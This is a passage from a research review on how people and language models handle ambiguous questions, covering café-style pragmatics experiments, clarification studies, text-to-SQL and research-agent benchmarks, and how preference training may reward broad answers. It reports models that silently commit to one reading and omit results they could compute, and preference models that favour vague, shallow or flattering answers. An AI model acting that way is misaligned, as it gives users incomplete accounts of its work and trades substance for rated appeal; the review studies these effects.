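| Soda | 3.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 8% | 3% |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2% | under 1% |
| Chardonnay | 1.0 | 1 | 0.0 | under 1% | under 1% |

The barista's most common answer is iced coffee alone because the customer would probably like it best, and the penalty for adding soda outweighs the likely benefit. Without a penalty for extra words, the full list becomes three times as common. A longer list can't make the customer worse off in this example, so only the penalty for each item keeps the barista from listing everything. The example leaves out the listener's time, which would be another reason to keep the answer short.

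The same thing happens with measured values. The researchers asked 453 people to rate how happy someone would be with one item if they had wanted another. Linglib, an online library of formal models from linguistics, uses these ratings in a simplified version of the model. Listing all three drinks scores about 7.1 out of 10 for usefulness, and mentioning only iced coffee scores about 5.6. Once the model subtracts a penalty of almost 1 for each item mentioned, mentioning only iced coffee scores higher.

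### What people said about iced tea

In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) tested how people and language models answer such questions. They recruited 162 people online and gave each four short scenes like the one in the café. Every scene included a good substitute for the requested item, something of a similar kind, and something unrelated. People typed their replies freely but couldn't copy and paste from the description.

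In this first experiment, 52% of replies mentioned only the best substitute. Another 18% mentioned the similar item, either alone or with the best substitute, and 20% offered no alternative. Only 10% listed everything, and almost nobody suggested just the unrelated item.

According to Linglib, the full model predicted that 62% of replies would mention the best substitute, 22% would mention no alternative and 14% would mention the similar item. These predictions are fairly close to what people did, but the model also predicted that fewer than 1% of replies would list everything, and people evidently do this more often.

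People might have picked the most similar drink without thinking about the customer's goal. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 130 recruits, in which they kept the question and the available items the same but changed the reason for asking. Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins describe one of the scenes in *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*. Someone asks, "Do you have a blanket?", and you have bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag and a carpet. In one version the asker is hosting a sleepover, so the sleeping bag is the best offer. In the other the asker has to pack a large mirror, so the bubble wrap is the best offer.

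People's suggestions changed with the reason for asking. The items' similarity to a blanket was the same in both versions, so this is better evidence that people were thinking about goals. But they weren't always as selective as in the café. A third of replies mentioned only the best item, another third mentioned other relevant items or a mixture, and just 3% listed everything.

The model can reproduce this pattern too, but only after the researchers adjust its weights. Linglib gives the best-fitting β as 0.96 for the café experiment and 0.29 for the one with changing goals. By this measure, people seem to care almost entirely about usefulness in the café scenes but mostly about giving information in the other experiment, even though its scenes are very similar. The formula describes both sets of replies but doesn't yet explain why the balance changes so much.

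### What language models said

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the same scenes to several language models, including GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations out of date. They made the task slightly easier for the models by always listing the best substitute first, whereas people saw the options in random order. The table shows results from the experiment with changing goals.

| Who answered | Only the best item | Everything | No alternative |
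|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3 without an example | 6% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-3 with an example of the reasoning | 28% | 39% | 0% |
| GPT-3 with an example answer | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3 with both | 45% | 9% | 0% |

A single example answer stopped GPT-3 from listing everything, but an explanation of the reasoning had little effect. Perhaps GPT-3 could already identify the useful item and needed an example of a good reply. It may also have copied the example's form, in which the answerer suggests one item. The example made its replies shorter, but 8% of them suggested the unrelated item, which people almost never did. Examples from the café experiment, where the most useful item was also similar to the requested one, worked less well when the most useful item was not the most similar.

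In their 2025 follow-up, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested newer models on the café scenes. They scored how much each model's mix of replies differed from people's, with 0 meaning the two matched. An even spread over the types of reply would score about 0.15. Without an example answer, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 0.28 and still listed everything more often than people did. With one, it scored 0.15. The 14-billion-parameter version went from 0.39 to 0.24, but the 7-billion-parameter version was slightly closer to people without the example. These models date from 2024, so current models may reply differently.

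The follow-up also suggests that models can judge usefulness better than their replies imply. GPT-4o mini rated how happy someone would be with each substitute, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with people's. The researchers then had it carry out separate steps of the answerer model, such as suggesting goals and rating items, and used the formula to combine the results. Several of these versions matched people's replies about as well as the original model or better, and did better than a single prompt that showed GPT-4o mini the whole chain of reasoning in one example.

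It is less certain how much the effort of producing a reply matters. The version in which GPT-4o mini supplied the goals, ratings and possible replies did not account for this effort, but it still mostly recommended the best substitute. That may be partly because GPT-4o mini often proposed several replies of that type, which gave the type more chances to be chosen. The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation, because a version with a fixed list of replies gave a similar result.

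They also asked 50 people to explain why it was reasonable for someone to mention a particular substitute. Of the explanations, 43% referred to the asker's goals or wishes, another 20% referred to features that would serve those goals, and only 21% referred to general similarity. The researchers call this mild support for their model, which seems right because people were justifying someone else's reply after the fact.

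### From choosing drinks to choosing readings

These experiments are about how people choose which options to mention, which is a different problem from choosing how to read a question. The barista knows what "Do you have iced tea?" means and has to guess only why the customer asked. Someone who answers "Are chiropractors considered doctors?" has to work out what the asker means. A person could be good at picking a substitute drink and still miss that the asker wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medication.

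Van Rooy's account does connect the two problems. He argues that the meaning of some questions is incomplete until the listener knows what decision the asker is trying to make. If a flight attendant asks a passenger who is about to get off a plane, "Do you know where you are?", "Helsinki" is a good answer. If a taxi driver asks this when the passenger is getting out, "Helsinki" suggests that the passenger is lost. Similarly, someone who needs painkillers probably wants to know whether chiropractors can prescribe them, while someone addressing an envelope wants to know about their title. Guessing the decision greatly helps an answerer work out which reading is intended.

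People may be better than models at imagining such situations. In a small test in the 2025 follow-up, 35 people each suggested three goals an asker might have. GPT-4o mini's suggestions were plausible but stayed closer to the requested item, while people more often thought of social reasons, such as getting it for a friend.

However, many questions on r/NoStupidQuestions don't seem to involve a decision. Someone who asks why cashiers don't have chairs is probably just curious. Benz points out that people expect a complete answer to questions they ask only for information, such as "Where do coral reefs grow?" Under the decision-based account, a Reddit commenter therefore has less reason to leave things out than a barista does. But a complete answer can address one reading of the question fully rather than nine partially. The person asking about chairs may only want to know whether a shop's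 rules forbid them.

### Why people can afford to be selective

Effort may explain some omissions that usefulness doesn't. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people list fewer options than models because people are more sensitive to the effort of replying. Their participants had to type every word and were paid £0.60, and Reddit commenters are usually unpaid. The researchers thought that penalizing length might make models' replies more like people's.

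A brief answer is also less risky if the other person can easily correct it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe conversation as grounding, a process in which people work together until they believe they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. They draw on the principle of least collaborative effort, which is that people try to reduce their combined work. A speaker can therefore say something short and slightly unclear if sorting out any misunderstanding would take less work than careful wording at the start.

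How much work it takes to correct a misunderstanding depends on the medium. In a café, a customer who dislikes coffee can make a face or say "Anything else?", and the barista will mention the soda. In writing, the customer would have to compose another message and wait for someone to read it. Reddit falls in between. The asker can correct an answerer in one line, but askers replied to only 7% of comments, so many misunderstandings probably went uncorrected.

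The ease of correcting an answer can't fully explain the difference between people and models, because someone using a chatbot can also reply within seconds. In the Reddit study, though, each model answered once, with no chance to follow up. A person who could answer only once might also write a more complete answer.

In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied how people handle unclear instructions when mistakes are easy to correct. They used 100 written dialogues between pairs of players in Minecraft, a game in which people build things from blocks. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't touch the blocks. The other, the builder, had to follow the architect's instructions.

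Builders mostly acted on the meaning they assumed and let the architect correct them. In one dialogue, the architect told the builder to place blocks on each side of "the previous one", which could have meant either of two blocks. The builder chose one and started placing blocks. The architect replied, "not the one you just placed", and the builder fixed it and asked, "like that?" When Madge and colleagues gave a language model the same instruction, it asked which of the two positions the architect meant.

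The dialogues included 16 unclear references to objects or places, and the human builders didn't ask directly about any of them. The best of the language models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, asked a relevant question about five. But the models had been told that they must ask a question if anything might be unclear, and the human builders hadn't, so the difference doesn't show that models are naturally more inclined to ask.

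The players asked 182 clarification questions in the dialogues, so they weren't reluctant to ask in general. Many of the questions were about missing details that affected what to build, such as "what color blocks?" Many of the unclear references made no practical difference, as when an architect said "that's perfect" without making clear what "that" was. This fits the decision-based account, since people asked when the answer would change what they did next. They sometimes misjudged when to ask, though. In another dialogue the builder guessed what "the same thing on the other side" meant and then had to rebuild a large part of the structure.

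Unlike the barista and the builder, a Reddit commenter can rely on other people in the thread to cover whatever one comment leaves out, which is another reason to be selective. A model answering alone can't do this. None of these experiments tested how much that matters.

People can also leave things out when they expect the listener to fill them in from shared knowledge. Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* using Dixit, a party game played with surreal picture cards. One player gives a clue to a card, and the others try to pick it out from a group. The clue-giver scores only if some players find the card and others don't, so a good clue has to be somewhat ambiguous.

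A human player gave the clue "Let it go", a song from the Disney film *Frozen*, for a card showing a woman in a wintry scene. Three of the four other players found the card. For the same card, GLM-4.6V-Flash, a small model from Zhipu AI, gave the clue "A woman in a long blue cloak", which fitted only that card.

Kommers and colleagues compared human clues with those of six fairly small models over 350 rounds. Two other AI models graded the clues, and their ratings agreed with those of a human panel about as well as the panel's members agreed with each other. When the models received only the rules, the graders judged 28% to 93% of their clues too specific, depending on the model, compared with 2% of human clues. About 43% of human clues relied on cultural knowledge, compared with 4% of the models' clues.

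The models improved when prompted to consider how the other players would interpret the clue and to prefer figurative language. The share of GLM's clues that were too specific fell from 93% to 12%, and Google's Gemma 3 came close to the human level. Part of the original gap may also come from the setup, because people chose which card to play, often with a clue already in mind, while the models had to describe whatever card they received. Kommers and colleagues expect that larger models could do better.

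Dixit rewards ambiguity, but most people who ask a question don't want an ambiguous answer, so the models' clues might have worked well in another setting. The clues also differ from the broad answers in the Reddit study, because extra detail in a clue rules out other interpretations, while extra material in an answer can address more of them. A model can therefore say more than a person would and still allow only one interpretation.

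## Why do other studies find that models settle on one reading?

In the Reddit study, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each touched on almost 80% of a question's listed readings. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave models with the same names 575 ambiguous questions and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Each model asked a clarifying question about only three of them and answered nearly all the rest directly. Su and Cardie describe this as committing to an answer without showing any doubt about the question.

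### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions in which annotators rewrote each ambiguous question as several specific ones. Of these, 425 were clear and 575 were ambiguous, and the ambiguous ones had about 4.3 rewrites each. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, all now at least a year old. Each model answered the questions and, in a separate task, judged whether each was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano then labelled the answers. The table shows six of the models.

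| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Answered (ambiguous questions) | Asked for clarification (ambiguous questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 99% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 96% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 97% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 93% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 92% | 0.5% |

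Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and the lowest rate was 86%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones.

The word "knowing" in the paper's title overstates how well the models could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Qwen 2.5 14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones. Each model's accuracy, averaged across the two kinds of question, was between 51% and 62%, while guessing would give 50%. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for most of the clear questions too.

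Some of these errors may come from AmbigQA's labels. *What Is a Clarification?* gives examples of questions that the dataset wrongly treats as ambiguous. One is "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", to which annotators gave extra readings by adding different years. A model that answers this question directly has not made an error.

Su and Cardie also added Wikipedia passages to the questions. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but most models then asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie think the models treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable and didn't check whether it still had several readings.

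### An answer to one reading or to several

GPT-5 nano labelled whether a response contained a refusal, a clarifying question or an answer, but not how many readings the answer addressed. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that replied "Scarlett Johansson" and one that gave both names with their films would both count as having "only answered".

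The study therefore shows that these models rarely asked a question before answering. It can't show how often they committed to one reading, stated an assumption, or covered several readings, because models that covered every reading of every question would have produced much the same results.

The labels are also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, refused none and asked a clarifying question in about 0.3% of cases, so at least 99.2% of its responses should count as "only answered", but the reported figure is 91.7%. GPT-5 nano apparently misapplied at least one label in about 7% of cases. This doesn't change the finding that clarifying questions were rare, but it makes the smaller differences between models less reliable.

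Su and Cardie's study does not contradict the Reddit one. A reply that covers a chiropractor's title, schooling and prescribing powers without asking anything would have high coverage in the Reddit study and count as a direct answer in Su and Cardie's.

### Counting the readings in database answers

Better evidence that models commit to one reading comes from text-to-SQL systems, which turn requests in ordinary language into database queries. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested four newer models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

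One of their requests asked for the average rental price of films per day. Suppose two films rent for $6 each, one for two days and the other for six. Their daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2. But dividing the average price by the average rental period, $6 by four days, gives $1.50. All four models averaged the daily prices. Sonnet and Luna mentioned the choice, and only Sonnet also gave the other calculation.

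Xu and colleagues built 204 sets of three requests. In each set, two requests specified one calculation each, and the third left the choice open. The requests were otherwise identical. If a model could handle both specific requests but gave only one result for the open request, it had left out a reading it could answer.

The models got 80% to 98% of the specific requests right. Among the sets where a model could compute both readings, Sonnet returned both for 58% of the open requests, Sol for 48%, Haiku for 31% and Luna for 15%. The models often gave only one reading even though the prompt told them to state any important assumption and provide queries for other supported readings.

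These models rarely treated clear requests as ambiguous. When the request specified the calculation, each model described the choice as open at most once in 204 responses. This is very different from GPT-4o's tendency to call clear questions ambiguous, although Xu and colleagues didn't ask their models for a direct judgement.

### Percentages that measure different things

Xu and colleagues counted how often a model gave every reading, while Srikanth and colleagues measured the share of readings each answer covered. With two readings, an answer that gives only one has 50% coverage. If every response gave at least one valid reading, Sonnet's average coverage would be 0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 50% = 79%, and Luna's would be about 58%.

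Sonnet's figure is close to the 77% from the Reddit study, but the same model left out a reading in 42% of cases. Likewise, a Reddit answer that mentions seven of nine readings would fail a test that required all nine. Much of the apparent gap between the studies comes from this difference in scoring.

Similar percentages don't mean similar behaviour, however. An answer that gives only one reading scores 50% if the question has two readings, but 11% if it has nine. The standards also differ, since the Reddit study counted a relevant remark, while the database study required a working query with the right result. By the looser standard of mentioning that a choice existed, the four models succeeded on 38% to 70% of open requests.

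Other researchers measure variety across repeated answers to the same prompt. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, had models write about a famous physicist 100 times. The models named only about 6% of the physicists on the corresponding Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. A model can repeat itself this way and still cover a lot within each answer, just as different models can give similar answers that are each broad.

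### Whether the model knows the other answers

A model may leave out a reading because it can't answer the question under that reading. *What Is a Clarification?* separates world ambiguity, which depends on how many valid answers a question has, from model ambiguity, which depends on how many of those answers a particular model can give. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has world ambiguity, but it has no model ambiguity for a model that can give only the answer for the 2016 film.

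In slightly simplified notation, W(x) is the set of valid answers to question x, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y. The answers available to the model are:

M(x) = { y in W(x) : p(y | x) > 0 }

In practice the probability must be more than negligible, because a language model assigns a tiny probability to almost any text. To build reference sets for factual questions, the researchers asked the model each specific version of a question ten times and counted an answer as available if the model gave it at least nine times.

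They derive a rule for responding from the size of M(x). A model with no available answer should abstain, a model with one should give it, and a model with two or more should ask for clarification. The rule is reasonable given the answers available to the model, but it does little to help the asker. Someone who means the 1967 film will be just as misled by "Scarlett Johansson" whether "Sterling Holloway" was unavailable to the model or the model left it out.

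M(x) also excludes readings that a model can identify but can't answer. For example, a model might be able to identify the 1967 film but not name the actor who voiced the snake. It could still explicitly limit its answer to the 2016 film, so missing knowledge doesn't always justify leaving the ambiguity unmentioned.

Su and Cardie's results suggest that knowledge is a serious limit on factual questions. When they separately asked each specific rewrite of an ambiguous question, the best model answered every rewrite correctly for just 21.6% of the questions. Models could not have covered every reading of most of the others, but they could often have covered some, because GPT-4o got 55% of the rewrites right, or about 2.4 per ambiguous question. Even the strongest model in *What Is a Clarification?* could give far fewer answers than the questions allowed.

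Lack of knowledge explains much less in the database study. Depending on the model, 72% to 94% of the readings left out of answers to open requests were computed correctly when the same model was asked for them alone. Xu and colleagues found a lower figure, 49% to 66%, on AMBROSIA, an older set of ambiguous database questions. But even when a model could answer every specific version of an AMBROSIA question, it gave all the readings of the ambiguous version only 12% to 28% of the time.

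Xu and colleagues call these omissions failures to report, but the term covers two different problems. When a request is vague, a model may fail to identify a reading it could compute, or it may recognize that there is a choice of readings and still give only one result. Among responses that mentioned the choice and came from models that could compute both readings, 10% to 65% gave only one result.

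### Readings that share sentences and readings that compete

The Reddit study's lists contain mostly compatible readings, such as why the US has so many stop signs and how well the signs work. The database study used rival readings throughout. In one question from BIRD, a standard test of text-to-SQL systems, someone asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a particular bank. Counting every matching record gives 2,260, and counting each account once gives 55. A model that covers both readings has to give both numbers and explain the difference.

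Kirsten and colleagues sort questions by whether they are underspecified and whether their set of valid answers is finite, which partly matches this distinction. "Why do people lie?" is underspecified and open-ended, with psychological, social and philosophical answers that are compatible with each other. "Which continent is the most diverse?" is also underspecified, but it has a handful of possible answers, and the right one depends on what "diverse" means. Many of the Reddit questions resemble the question about lying, while the AmbigQA and database questions are closer to the one about continents.

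Models may cover compatible readings more often because each one takes little extra writing. Or the coverage may be accidental, since a general paragraph on a subject will touch on several compatible readings without any intent to cover them, while giving two different counts of the same accounts has to be deliberate.

Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because the models' behaviour varied widely even when all the readings were rivals. Among the sets it could compute, Sonnet returned both readings for 68% of the requests about how to average, 43% of those about what to count and only one of the 22 about ties. Xu and colleagues point out that ties and counting choices are hidden in the query code and not mentioned in the request. A model that writes a query for "the tallest superhero" may return one row without checking whether two heroes share the record.

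### Room for more than one answer

The answer format can make it impossible to cover more than one reading. In an early experiment, reported in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) had people and models reply X or Y to sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon." The letter might depend on whether the sentence mentioned an animal or on whether it mentioned an outdoor place. People and models could give only one letter, so the experiment measured how well they picked the intended rule and did not test whether they would rather cover both.

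This problem is milder for short factual answers. *What Is a Clarification?* compares two ways of eliciting the answers GPT-5.5 can give to 100 carefully checked questions. Sampling a single short answer 50 times recovered 58% of them on average, while asking once for a list of all plausible answers recovered 69%. Kirsten and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to name famous people in various professions. Every model they tested named more distinct people when asked for several in one message than when asked for one person that many times.

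Inviting alternatives also mattered in the database study. For 55 of the request sets, Xu and colleagues compared one response to the prompt that invited alternatives with five responses that contained only a query. Sonnet's single response included both readings for 34 sets, while no model's five query-only responses together included both for more than 14.

But format can't easily explain why the Reddit answers were broader. The Reddit study's five-sentence limit was meant to discourage breadth, while Xu and colleagues asked for other readings and left space for two extra queries. If space and encouragement mattered most, the database answers should have been broader.

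### Research agents and vague requests

Deep research agents have far more room to cover several readings of a question, because they search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested three of these agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools.

Three junior researchers' queries to DR Tulu were collected over two weeks to find out what people leave out of their requests. In 176 cases, a researcher had reworded a query and added information. The first version lacked limits such as a time period or population in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Some lacked more than one of these.

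Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing tests. Each agent answered the full and the vague versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded both reports against the full query. With all the details removed, scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the test, but the accuracy of the citations did not change significantly.

GPT-5.4 mini classified how each agent handled the missing information, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 192 responses. The table shows results for the vaguest queries, with ranges across the three tests.

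| Agent | Asked for clarification | Stated an assumption and continued | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The agents had extra room but did not discuss the ambiguity in most reports. However, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification far more often than any of Su and Cardie's models, perhaps because it is harder to give any answer to a vague research request than to "Who played Annie?"

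These categories don't measure coverage either. A report that discusses several readings without commenting on the query would count as showing no sign of noticing the ambiguity. The category for stated assumptions includes reports that name one reading and reports that name several.

One full query was about how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans*, a fungus that catches tiny worms. With only "a fungus" in place of the species name, DR Tulu covered two interpretations, other worm-trapping fungi and structures inside mushrooms, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Another query was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the report focused more on bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

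Both reports lost marks for missing the original subject, although one covered two readings and the other mainly drifted to a different use of the drug. So we can't tell from the scores alone whether an agent committed to one reading or spread its effort across several. The search records suggest some spreading, since all three agents switched between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches with fewer details when the queries were vaguest.

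Stating an assumption didn't reliably improve a report's score. In three of the four types of vague query, reports with a stated assumption lost more marks than reports with no sign that the agent had noticed the problem. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents mainly noticed the most serious gaps, which were harder to fill by guessing. A score for a single report also leaves out any correction the asker makes afterwards.

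### How the findings fit together

| Study | Questions and readings | Answer format | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srikanth and colleagues | Everyday questions, mostly compatible readings | Up to five sentences | Share of listed readings touched on | 77% on average |
| Su and Cardie | Factual questions, mostly rival readings | Direct answer | Whether the model answered, refused or asked | Asked about 0.2–4.9% of ambiguous questions |
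| Xu and colleagues | Database requests, two rival readings | Query, with alternatives invited | Whether the answer gave both readings | Both in 15–58% of the sets a model could compute |
| Wen and colleagues | Research requests with details removed, mixed readings | Long report | Whether the agent asked, stated an assumption or did neither | Neither in 48–93% of reports on the vaguest queries |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Requests with many valid answers | One answer, repeated many times | Share of valid answers that appeared across repeats | 2–24% of reference lists of famous people, all models pooled |
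| Tamkin and colleagues | Sentences to sort, two rival rules | One letter | Whether the letter matched the intended rule | Best models matched or beat people when learning from examples |

The best-supported explanation is that the studies count different things. This fully explains why the Reddit study's findings conflict with Su and Cardie's, because a model can cover many readings without asking a question or admitting any doubt. It also explains much of the numerical gap with the database study. Missing knowledge limits models on factual questions but matters little for database requests, where models could usually compute the readings they left out.

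Nobody has properly tested whether models cover compatible readings more readily than rival ones. The Reddit and database studies differ in the kind of readings they use, but also in their models, formats and standards for a match. A fair test would give the same models both kinds of question, with equally long lists of readings and the same five-sentence limit, and count a reading as covered only if the model answered it correctly.

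## What in training could make models cover many readings?

Srikanth and colleagues suggest that models learned to write broad answers from training on people's satisfaction, but they didn't test this. For it to be true, the ratings used in training would have to favour breadth, and models would have to learn that preference from them. There is fairly good evidence that some automated raters favour broad, shallow answers, but much weaker evidence that this is why models cover many readings.

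### How choices between answers become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people, called raters, a question with two answers and record which answer each rater prefers. They train a separate preference model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, called a reward. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher rewards.

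Many preference models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two rewards into the probability that answer x beats answer y:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

Here r(x) and r(y) are the rewards. If they are equal, each answer is equally likely to win. The difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, so it can be calculated from how often an answer wins. An answer that wins two comparisons in three has odds of 2 to 1, so its reward is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.

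These rewards depend on how often an answer wins, and a rater who slightly prefers it counts as much as one who badly needs it.

### Three raters with three readings

Suppose a question has three readings, A, B and C, and equal numbers of raters have each one in mind. A full answer to A alone is worth 10 to the raters who have A in mind and nothing to the others. A thin answer to all three is worth 2 to everyone.

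Raters who hold reading A choose the full answer, and the rest choose the thin one. The thin answer wins two-thirds of comparisons, so its reward is higher by ln 2, even though its average value is 2 and the full answer's is 3.33. Similarly, a detailed account of the law on whether chiropractors can prescribe could lose to a few lines that also mention chiropractors' title and schooling.

The result changes with the share of raters who hold reading A.

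| Share of raters who hold A | Comparisons the thin answer wins | Its reward advantage | Average value of the full answer to A | Average value of the thin answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 2 |
| 33% | 67% | 0.69 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | −1.39 | 8 | 2 |

The full answer has the higher average value once more than 20% of raters hold reading A, but it doesn't win most comparisons until more than 50% do. Between those points, most raters prefer the other answer, even though it is worse on average. When most raters share a reading, they prefer an answer that commits to it. The argument therefore works best for poorly posed questions, and it doesn't explain why a model would answer a clear question broadly.

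Training can also turn a modest advantage into a near-certainty. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and a setting β controls the strength of the penalty. In the standard version, fully successful training multiplies the odds of the thin answer over the full one by exp(advantage / β). If the advantage is ln 2 and β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The model would almost never write the full answer, even though a third of raters preferred it.

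*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the preference model doesn't receive, such as the rater's income. A reading that the rater has in mind but doesn't state fits this definition.

They proved that, given unlimited comparisons between random pairs of answers, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose the candidates are the thin answer and one full answer to each of three readings. A full answer beats each other full answer half the time and the thin answer a third of the time, for an average of 0.44. The thin answer beats each full answer two-thirds of the time, so it averages 0.67 and ranks first.

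Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's value. Different readings of a question don't meet this condition, because the value of a full answer varies between 0 and 10 while the thin answer stays at 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

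Hidden context can also make answers narrower. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, although the students who need it would benefit greatly from hearing about it. The theorem holds, but whether hidden context makes answers broader or narrower depends on who the raters are and which answers they compare.

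### How often raters hold different readings

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements to find their causes. In 20% of the MultiPref sample and 22% of the HelpSteer2 sample, the request was underspecified and the two answers were based on different valid readings of it.

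For example, one user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer described the server's good qualities, while the other showed a command prompt ready for input.

If the samples are typical, different readings play a part in about 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. That is enough to affect training, but most comparisons don't depend on different readings. Both answers in the database example were narrow, so the example doesn't show that raters would have chosen a broad one.

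Preference models tend not to reflect these disagreements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard ones favored one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice for each pair. In the three-reading example, the majority of three randomly chosen raters would prefer the thin answer 20 times in 27, which raises its reward advantage from 0.69 to 1.05. Preference models trained on every rater's choice also favored one answer too strongly, so majority voting is only part of the problem.

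The researchers worry that this kind of training produces answers suited to a single perspective instead of broad ones. Either outcome is possible, because training reinforces whichever kind of answer raters prefer most often. If raters see only narrow answers, the most popular reading wins, so a broad answer can win only if some of the answers they compare are broad.

### Preference models and vague answers

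A preference model might also favour breadth when everyone agrees on what the question means. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether preference models overvalue length, structure, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness in answers. They define vagueness as making broad statements that cover many aspects of a subject superficially.

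The vagueness test used 100 questions about research on language processing. GPT-4o answered each one, then rewrote its answer to touch briefly on a wider range of aspects. It then rewrote that vague version to go deeper into the most relevant aspect. Each pair of rewrites compared breadth with depth at roughly the same length, which the Reddit study did not do.

Three of the researchers voted on every pair, and their majority vote set the human preference. Four preference models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs. On average, their scores went against the human majority in more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. They scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs. Three general-purpose models used as judges, including GPT-4o, also differed strongly from people on vagueness.

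One question was how researchers had studied generating clarifying questions. People preferred an answer that described particular methods and what they could do. The preference model chose one with headings such as data, evaluation, applications and future directions, but little under each.

The researchers then retrained the preference models on counterexamples. They took pairs of answers from the original training data in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make the losing answer vague. They used 1,000 of the resulting pairs to train the models to score the original winner higher. The share of test pairs in which the models favoured the vague answer fell by 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.5 to 43.2). Disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points (9.4 to 36.0). Scores on RewardBench, a general test of preference models, barely changed.

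This is good evidence that preference models can favour breadth over depth and that different training data can reduce this preference. The size of the improvement is less certain, because GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both retraining and testing from the same instructions, and the preference models may have partly learned to recognise its style. The only human voters were researchers who had set out to study vagueness as a flaw, and they judged questions that call for technical detail. Ordinary people asking everyday questions might like a broad overview more than these researchers did.

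It is also unclear why the preference models favoured vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague claims less because these are harder to prove wrong, but didn't test this. They found that preference models can exaggerate weak patterns in people's choices. In their rewritten pairs, the average correlation between the five features and the preference models' choices was 0.36, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

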